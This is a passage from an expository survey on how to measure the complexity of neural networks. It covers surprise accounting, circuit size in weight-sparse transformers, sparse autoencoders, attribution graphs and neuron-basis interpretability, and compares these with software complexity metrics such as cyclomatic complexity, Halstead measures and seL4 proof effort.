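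Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) applied the idea to the same task of finding a maximum. The method roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst case, and its results are much closer to the true accuracy.

ARC uses surprise accounting when there is no proof whose length can be measured. The total surprise is the number of bits needed for the facts that an explanation relies on, plus the surprise that remains once those facts are known. ARC's introductory example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each combination. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit and raises the probability of TRUE from ½ to ¾, which reduces the total to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half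 of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

Surprise accounting resembles a two-part code, but it has to explain the circuit as it is. A two-part code for the circuit's outputs would replace the circuit with a simpler one that always outputs TRUE.

The totals depend on a reference class, which is the set of systems assumed to be possible and the probability assigned to each. An OR gate takes 1 bit because the example assumes that AND and OR are equally likely. If three quarters of gates were ORs, it would take 0.4 bits. ARC researchers acknowledged in 2024 that their choice of reference class was arbitrary and that they had not solved this problem. Until they do, comparing two networks by surprise requires an agreed reference class, just as comparing them by description length requires an agreed code.

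ARC's *AlgZoo* applies the method to trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection in training, with both measured in bits. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 random networks is about 10 bits of selection.

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | State of understanding |
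|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | full, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

For the smallest network, 18 of the 40 bits come from checking the signs and relative sizes of numbers. The other 22 come from two pairs of coefficients that match to within about 1 part in 2,000. Rescaling the neurons to a standard form adds no bits because it works for any weights, so this score avoids one problem with weight-based measures. In the 432-parameter network, ARC identified what five of the 16 neurons compute, but most of the others have too many connections for the same approach.

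### Estimating without samples

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. The goal is to use a network's weights to make an estimate at least as accurate as one obtained by running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computing. ARC generally expects this to be easier than full understanding, but would still consider success on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

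The main result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output without running it on any input. Their method tracks the neurons' average activations from layer to layer and how pairs of neurons vary together. More detailed versions also track how groups of three or four vary together. For polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, they proved that the best version reduces the computation needed, compared with sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width when the required error is small enough.

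In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples require, it had an error under 30% for events with probabilities around 1 in 570,000. That many samples would almost always miss such an event.

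The random network with four hidden layers has 327,680 weights, but its average output is easier to estimate than that of a trained network with 432 weights. The random network is far more complex by description length, but because it lacks structure, an estimate can assume that its parts are unrelated. Training creates relations between the weights, and an estimate that ignores them is inaccurate.

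For trained networks, ARC plans to record this structure as training creates it and give it to the estimator. One ARC researcher suggests that the record for AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with a short one that reruns the training and continuing with longer ones that run faster. The same researcher wrote in 2026 that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve the estimates, but the contest uses random networks.

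Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues in *returning to arc* that every computational phenomenon probably has an explanation, including the behaviour of the largest models. He gives less than even odds that finding explanations for what a network has learned is not much harder than training it. At present, anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of maths problem by running it, but nobody can predict the rate from its weights.

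## Counting circuits and features

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model, so researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. They look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and often treat the circuit's size as a measure of how hard the model is to interpret.

### Extracting and sizing a circuit

Measuring a circuit's size requires a task, a target accuracy, a way to switch off parts of the network, and a search for the fewest parts that still meet the target. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe each step in detail in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model trained on Python code has to choose between two possible next tokens. For example, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it in one task, and remember whether a variable holds a set or a string in another. The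 target was an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

Gao and colleagues switch off a part of the network by fixing its activation at its average over the training text. A neuron with an average output of 0.3 then outputs 0.3 whatever the input, so it carries no information. To search for a small circuit, they give each part a number that determines whether it is kept, and training adjusts these numbers to lower the task loss plus a penalty for each part kept. They ran 256 such searches for each model and task while tuning the settings, and the later ones did far better than the first. Since finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, the sizes they report are upper bounds on the smallest possible size.

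Each node in a circuit is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. A model's score is the geometric mean of its circuits' edge counts across tasks, which limits the influence of any one large circuit. For example, circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 and an ordinary mean of 370.

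### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training text equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

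The team then chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a researcher-day on each. The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It contains a detector neuron that responds to either kind of quotation mark and a classifier neuron that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the string.

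| Behaviour | Parts in the explanation | Edges joining those parts to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a quotation | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Closing a nested list | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283, or 1,500 with the parts left out of the explanation |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The list circuit has fewer edges than the quotation circuit, but its parts have many more connections to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues thought someone might trace the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but doubted that anyone could do so for the other two circuits.

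Their explanation of the list circuit did lead to a correct prediction. The model estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. The signal from two open brackets averages 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

### Larger models with smaller circuits

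Gao and colleagues found that allowing fewer nonzero weights, with the total parameter count fixed, shrank a model's circuits but made its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed also shrank the circuits, and it improved the predictions. The wider models were therefore more capable and, judged by circuit size, easier to interpret, even though they had more parameters.

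A wider model spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer connections. But the positions of those weights take more bits to record. Recording the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million possible positions and 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. A larger model can therefore have smaller circuits but a longer description. Longer training improved the model's predictions but, unlike widening, generally made the circuits larger, much as it raised the estimated LLC of the Pythia models.

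Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still report that limit in their November 2026 survey. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in these small models.

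One way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. In a first test, researchers altered the quotation classifier in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

Work since then has mostly tested the small sparse models more thoroughly. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) uses language models to check automatically whether single weights make sense over the whole training distribution, since part of a model may have one function in the task under study and another elsewhere. Results for image models are less encouraging. Circuits in sparse versions had about 2.5 times fewer edges than those in dense ones, but the sparse models' neurons were no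 more selective and their features no easier to interpret.

### Small circuits that mislead

A pruning search may find a set of parts that does the task differently from the full network. In a replication with three English-language tasks, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although on one task only some of them did. The sizes depended heavily on how the search switched parts off. For choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, about 10 nodes were enough when the other nodes output zero, but about 100 were needed when they output their average values.

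Drori then applied pruning to a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The network had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task was smaller, which is somewhat reassuring.

This is partly because the network rescales its final activations to a standard size. If 100 nodes each push slightly towards the right answer, a circuit that keeps five of them pushes only a twentieth as hard. But if pruning has also removed most other activity, the rescaling makes up the difference. When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at their values in the full network, the circuits became much larger.

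The search can also find a circuit that follows the wrong rule. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him" because it refers to Leo. In the examples used for pruning, the two people were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second person's gender. Of 100 searches that differed only in their random seed, 77 found a circuit that met the loss target, but many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the correct pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81% of such sentences right.

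A better search would not fully remove this ambiguity. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and kept the networks small enough to test every possible circuit. They found dozens of circuits that reproduced one network's outputs perfectly, and most of those circuits fitted several logical interpretations. The size of the smallest circuit is still well defined, even if several circuits share it, but that size alone is no evidence that the network uses any particular one of them.

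### What to count

These counts treat neurons and channels as the units. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are poor units because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons.

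For example, a network with only two hidden neurons can reproduce three inputs if only one input is on at a time. The hidden neurons have no nonlinearity, and the three outputs use ReLUs. Each input sets the hidden neurons to a different point on a circle, with the points 120° apart. Each output computes how far the hidden values lie in the direction of the matching input's point. The first input sets the hidden neurons to (1, 0), so the outputs receive 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLUs turn these into 1, 0 and 0.

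Rotating the three points and the directions used to compute the outputs by 15° preserves the function but changes the number of neurons in a circuit. The table gives the smallest number of neurons that can exactly reproduce each input when all the others output zero.

| Unit | Units in the hidden layer | Needed for input 1 | Needed for input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron, after rotation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
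| Feature | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After the rotation, one neuron alone still gives an output of 0.93 for input 1, so a tolerance of 10% would bring that count back to 1. The residual stream of many transformers allows the same kind of rotation, so two networks that compute the same function can have different counts of residual channels.

### Sparse autoencoders

Counting features requires a method for finding them. The most common is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation vector x, it calculates a strength fᵢ for each direction dᵢ, with most strengths equal to zero. A typical version learns the strengths and directions by minimising

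|x − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where no strength is negative, each direction has length 1, and λ sets how strongly the method favours using few directions. In the small network above, a dictionary of three entries could recover the three inputs' directions, whereas one with two entries could not.

Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training it, so the size is not a measurement of the model.

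| Model | Dictionary sizes that researchers have trained |
|---|---|
| One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 to 98,304 |
| GPT-4 | up to 16 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million |

In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments of 2024, larger dictionaries yielded more features, with no sign of a limit. About 2% of the smallest dictionary's entries, 35% of the middle one's and 65% of the largest one's were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The three dictionaries therefore had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features for the same model. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. The model could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

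In 2024 OpenAI researchers found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reconstruct their activations with the same accuracy. When they replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry dictionary, the model performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing. The number of features needed for a given accuracy may therefore measure complexity better than the dictionary's size alone, but it still depends on the accuracy chosen and the training method.

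Dictionary entries do not seem to be basic units either. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues moved entries from large dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, and many of them split into simpler parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. No dictionary size is clearly the right one, because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations.

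The features found also depend on the random seed used in training. In the same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders of equal size on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only about 30% of the features were shared. Human concepts do not provide a natural unit for counting either. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that in the language model Gemma 2 2B, a human concept rarely corresponded to a single dictionary entry and usually required several together.

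A count of directions also assumes that each direction has one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Adding two vectors that each worked for one task could produce behaviour suited to an unrelated third task. These trained vectors may not resemble anything the model uses by itself, but they show that the number of directions need not equal the number of things the model can do with them.

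### Attribution graphs

To find a circuit, researchers must work out how features affect one another. Anthropic's method uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a multi-layer perceptron from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and helps predict the outputs of the perceptrons in that layer and all later ones. Researchers replace the perceptrons with these features and build an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the model's output on a single prompt. The graph includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to capture. It takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why tokens attend to particular other tokens.

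In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model at the time, with a dictionary of 30 million features. According to the companion paper, a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers grouped related features by hand and drew simpler diagrams. They found the graphs satisfactory for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even those graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours.

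The graphs' edges are also hard to count. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that because features share the residual stream, a large weight can join two features that never interact on real data. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the joined features were never active together in millions of tokens. A count of all nonzero weights between features would include these connections. Counting for one prompt leaves them out, but the count then has to be repeated for every prompt.

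The replacement can also change the shape of the circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical network with a known mechanism, in which cross-layer transcoders turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. If the same happened in a language model that finds a city's state and then the state's capital, the graph might show the city leading straight to the capital. The replacement's behaviour would match the model's, but the graph would omit a step that an auditor might want to know about.

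This work now looks less likely to produce a complete count for a production model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from decomposing whole models towards monitoring and investigating misbehaviour.

### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 to minimise the description length of the parts the network uses on each input.

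A 100 × 100 weight matrix contains 10,000 numbers, but a part that is the product of one column and one row takes only 199 free numbers to describe. If an input needs three such parts from a list of 1,000, describing them takes about 600 numbers, plus 10 bits per part to identify it in the list. Splitting the matrix into more and simpler parts means each part takes fewer numbers to describe, but it lengthens the list and may increase the number of parts each input needs. In principle, this trade-off determines how many parts there are, so the researcher does not have to choose the number, as they would for the size of a dictionary. In practice, the researcher still has to decide how much weight to give each goal in training.

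In a toy network that compressed five inputs into two neurons, the method found five parts, one per input. Larger networks need a stricter test of which parts are unnecessary for a given input. A member of the team commented on Drori's post that a search that can choose exactly which parts to switch off can pick parts whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result with very few parts left. Later versions of the method therefore switch off random or adversarially chosen sets of the supposedly unnecessary parts.

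The newest version gives much lower counts than sparse autoencoders do. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) notes that this version finds fewer live parts in a transformer's MLPs than there are neurons. By contrast, the largest feature dictionary for the 512-neuron transformer had 256 times as many features as there were neurons.

### The return to neurons

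In late 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

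Much of the difference comes from better tools and from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself". These triggers might seem unrelated to someone who looks only at the finished neuron, but anyone who followed its training would see one job that had grown. The 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations the count includes, and Cammarata advises against treating it as precise.

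In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron adds only one concept, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented related concepts, so a circuit can be large even when its units are interpretable.

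Neurons also compare well with dictionary features as units for building circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. Gao and colleagues say that earlier circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes to explain a model's behaviour. The two figures can't be compared directly because they are based on different standards of success, but they cast doubt on the idea that features always give smaller circuits.

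Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how many neurons a model needs at any one time. When they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

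A small share can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The table covers the four families of dense models, and its last column compares the largest model in each family with the smallest.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in parameters and in neurons needed |
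|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 100-fold and 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 23-fold and 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 7-fold and 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 4-fold and 1.4-fold |

Within each model family, the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rises. The same experiment could therefore support the view that larger models are simpler or that they are more complex. The number depends on more than parameter count, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

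Critics doubt that readable neurons make a model much easier to understand. A *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone could know what each neuron responds to without understanding how hundreds of thousands of them work together on each token to produce the model's behaviour.

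### Circuit size and effort

A circuit with 10 edges probably takes less time to understand than one with 1,000 from the same model and method, but there is very little evidence about how strongly size and effort are related. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". The only effort they report is about a day for each of three circuits, all chosen because they seemed simple. The list circuit took about as long as the quotation circuit, although the parts in its explanation had seven times as many connections to the rest of the model.

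Across methods, the number of edges in a circuit is a poor guide to how long it takes to understand. An attribution graph with tens of thousands of edges takes a few hours, while the quotation circuit, with 9 edges, took a day. The time depends more on the standard of explanation than on the number of edges. People who read an attribution graph start with features that already have labels and settle for a partial account, whereas Gao and colleagues accounted for every connection in the quotation circuit and checked their descriptions by experiment.

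Circuit size becomes a less reliable measure when researchers optimize for it. Drori switched to setting unused nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later thought the larger circuits might have been more faithful. An auditor who trusted the smaller circuit would spend less time reading it but could reach the wrong explanation.

A circuit's size also depends on which inputs it is meant to explain. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Tigges and colleagues, points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. The size of a circuit extracted from quotation marks in Python code applies only to that task, and is little help in estimating how long it would take to find a behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

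These studies assume that circuit size measures how much effort a circuit takes to interpret, but none of them tested this directly. A direct test would time people as they interpreted circuits of different sizes, all extracted with the same units, loss target and removal method, and then check whether their explanations predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs.

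## Field data on complexity metrics for conventional software

Software engineers have checked their complexity metrics against decades of fault records, but nobody has yet timed people as they interpret neural network circuits of different sizes. The fault records show that a plausible metric can appear to predict faults when it measures only program size.

### Three metrics for one function

The simplest metric is lines of code, usually excluding blank lines and comments. The function below has ten lines. It counts how many of n temperatures exceed a limit and returns that count or 3, whichever is smaller.

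```
def count_hot(temps, n, limit):
    hot = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if temps[i] > limit:
            hot = hot + 1
        i = i + 1
    if hot > 3:
        hot = 3
    return hot
```

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It comes from a program's control-flow graph, in which each statement is a node and each possible step from one statement to the next is an edge. With E edges, N nodes and P separate routines, the formula is

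E − N + 2P

The nine lines after the header are nine nodes with 11 edges between them, so the score is 11 − 9 + 2 = 4. For a single routine, it is quicker to count the decisions and add one. This function has one "while" and two "if" statements, which also gives 4.

Cyclomatic complexity counts independent paths, but the number of possible paths can be far larger. Ten "if" statements in a row score 11 but allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of outcomes. Similarly, a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n on-off patterns.

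Maurice Halstead's 1977 measures treat a program as a sequence of operators (symbols and keywords) and operands (names and numbers). Tools differ in what they count. Excluding its header and colons, this function uses eight distinct operators (=, +, <, >, [ ], while, if, return) a total of 15 times and eight distinct operands (hot, i, n, temps, limit, 0, 1, 3) a total of 20 times.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
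|---|---|---|
| Length | all operators + all operands | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Vocabulary | distinct operators + distinct operands | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Volume | length × log₂(vocabulary) | 35 × 4 = 140 bits |
| Difficulty | (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (all operands ÷ distinct operands) | 4 × 2.5 = 10 |
| Effort | difficulty × volume | 1,400 |

Volume is a description length under a crude code that uses the same number of bits for every symbol. Halstead added difficulty and effort to try to estimate the mental work of programming from volume.

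### The size confound

Longer programs tend to have more decisions, more symbols and more faults, so a metric may predict faults simply because it rises with the amount of code. This is the size confound. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) illustrates it with invented data on coupling, the extent to which one class (a unit of object-oriented code) relies on others. The report became a widely cited journal article in 2001.

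| Classes | Faulty, high coupling | Faulty, low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| Large only | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small only | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Coupling looks like an excellent predictor in the first row. Among classes of similar size it predicts nothing.

They then looked for the effect in real data from 174 C++ classes in a telecommunications framework. Users' failure reports had revealed 192 faults in 70 of these classes. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation, first with the metric alone in the model and then with lines of code added.

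| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Change in odds, metric alone | Change in odds, size controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the methods' cyclomatic complexities | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods in the class plus methods they call (RFC) | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to those inherited | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Number of coupled classes | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

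Five metrics were significantly associated with faults when tested alone, but none was after controlling for size. Size remained significant in every model and raised the odds of a fault by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. Two other metrics had no association with faults even when tested alone.

The study covered only one system, and 174 classes is a small sample for separating the effects of two quantities with a correlation of 0.88. El Emam and colleagues checked that this correlation was not making their estimates unstable, but they could still have missed a small effect of the sum of cyclomatic complexities. Their result is better evidence that earlier studies had proved too little than that the metrics carry no information.

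A broader test used models that learn from faults in some software projects to predict faults in others. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* (2018) compares the published results of such models with two rules that need no training data. One rule, ManualDown, treats larger modules as more likely to be faulty, and the other, ManualUp, does the same for smaller modules. These rules performed about as well as or better than most of the published models, including many new ones. According to Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, the survey covered 72 studies and the successful rule was ManualDown.

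Suppose a module of 1,000 lines has five faults and one of 100 lines has one. A reviewer is more likely to find at least one fault in the large module, but would find twice as many faults per line in the small one. Which module should be ranked first depends on whether reading time counts, and the same would be true of any ranking of networks for audit.

### The case for the metrics

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics"*, rejected controlling for size, arguing that a confounder must causally precede the variable it confounds and that engineers can measure many object-oriented metrics no later than size. This is a fair objection to conclusions about what causes faults, but it matters less to someone looking for faults in finished code, who can easily count the lines. Before the code exists, though, a count of planned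 methods may be useful because it helps predict size.

Some metrics do provide information that size does not. Xu and colleagues studied 118 components of applications built on language models, using commit history to measure how much maintenance each had needed. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely a metric and an outcome are related after removing what lines of code can explain from both. This reduced the correlation with maintenance from 0.39 to 0.06 for cyclomatic complexity, but only from 0.49 to 0.30 for RFC and from 0.47 to 0.24 for Halstead's volume. RFC counts distinct methods, so two components of the same length can have very different scores. On 20 components from other projects, however, RFC's partial correlation was only 0.08, and those of the Halstead measures were negative.

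Cyclomatic complexity is also useful for purposes other than predicting faults. A tester who wants to cover a set of independent paths needs to know how many there are, even if that number does not improve on fault predictions based on code length. Huntsman (2020), in *Path homology as a stronger analogue of cyclomatic complexity*, argues that the metric can guide testing and reverse engineering, and that some criticism of it concerns ambiguities in source code that disappear in compiled programs, where every decision is a jump. The metric also has no agreed replacement.

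A module's change history may predict faults better than its finished code does. According to Xu and colleagues, Todd Graves and colleagues found in 2000 that, in a telephone system of 1.5 million lines, the number of past changes to a module predicted future faults better than any metric of the code itself.

### The effort of proving software correct

The labour needed to prove that a program meets its specification is a closer measure of the difficulty of verification than fault records are. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and access to hardware). Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Their proof ran to about 200,000 lines of script for the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines for every line of C. The proof took about 11 person-years, plus another nine for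 tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, whereas designing and writing the kernel had taken about two.

Later changes to the kernel showed that proof effort is only loosely related to the amount of code changed. One set of new features modified 12% of the code in the kernel's prototype and added another 37%, and proving the result correct took 32% of the effort spent until then. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took 17% of the original proof effort, because it altered how the kernel creates and deletes access rights. This broke invariants (facts that must hold at every step) on which proofs throughout the kernel relied. Line counts and cyclomatic complexity do not measure how many other proofs rely on a piece of code.

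Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found a better predictor in 2015, the size of the formal statement being proved. They compared statement size with the size of the complete proof for about 15,000 lemmas from the seL4 proofs and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured statement size by counting the definitions a statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The same group had earlier found that labour rises in proportion to proof size.

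The best fit came from an adjusted count that leaves out definitions the proof did not need, which can be identified only after the proof is finished. Even so, this predictor describes both the program and the property. That agrees with the solver runs on networks, where changing the property could make the same weights easy or hard to verify. The predictor would not help much with the ACAS Xu networks, because a given property takes a statement of the same size for each of the 45 networks, which have identical layouts.

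### A binding limit

NASA (2022) made cyclomatic complexity part of its mandatory software engineering requirements, in a version in force until 8 March 2027. The rule, *SWE-220*, requires project managers to ensure that every safety-critical software component scores 15 or lower. A project manager or technical authority can waive the limit for a component after reviewing the case and giving a reason. The agency's chief engineer had commissioned a NASA study on whether to require such limits.

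The testing argument is the sounder part of the rationale. A function that scores 15 needs at least 15 test cases to cover a full set of independent paths, and testers can plan for that number. The rule's accompanying guidance also says that the most complex functions tend to contain the most defects. It does not identify the studies behind this claim, and function size would produce the same pattern by itself, since longer functions tend to have both higher scores and more defects.

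The guidance recommends splitting routines that exceed the limit. A routine with 20 decisions scores 21 and needs a waiver. If a programmer splits it into two routines with ten decisions each, both score 11 and comply, although the total rises to 22. The split may well make the code easier to read and test, but only if each half makes sense on its own. The limit works tolerably well as a trigger for review because a person then looks at the code.

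### Scoring a network as a program

The network scores below are original calculations for illustration, not published results. If each ReLU counts as one decision, based on the sign of its input, a network of 4,804 ReLUs has a cyclomatic complexity of 4,805 whatever its weights. The two small digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs would both get this score, although one took 39 times as long to verify as the other. If max(0, z) instead counts as a primitive operation, like addition, the program has no decisions and its score is 1.

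Writing each neuron as its own routine gives a third answer. Each routine then has one decision and scores 2, well within NASA's limit, and the 4,804 routines total 9,608. Nothing about the network makes one of these answers better than the others.

Other ways of counting fare no better on the ACAS Xu networks.

| What is counted | Score for each of the 45 networks |
|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity, each ReLU a decision | 301 |
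| Cyclomatic complexity, each ReLU a primitive operation | 1 |
| Independent loops in the wiring diagram (connections − nodes + 1) | 12,691 |
| Halstead volume of the network written out as formulas | about 731,000 bits |

The last figure assumes that no two weights are equal, and it exceeds the 426,000 bits needed to store the weights at full precision. The scores range from 1 to 731,000, and none of them can distinguish one network from another.

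A branch the program can never take is dead code, so one could count only unstable neurons as decisions. The weights then do affect the score. The two digit classifiers average 122 and 547, and the one with the higher score also has the longer solver time. But this score is the number of unstable neurons plus one, so it too depends on the input region and the verifier.

Code metrics rely on people having written the program in parts that they chose and named. A programmer adds an "if" because some case needs separate treatment, so the number of decisions carries information about the task. In a network, the designer fixes the number of ReLUs before training, and every ReLU has the same form whether it ends up doing something important or nothing. Lines of code, the baseline that most metrics fail to beat, also have no good counterpart in networks, because programs usually grow as programmers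 add features, whereas training leaves a network's parameter count unchanged.

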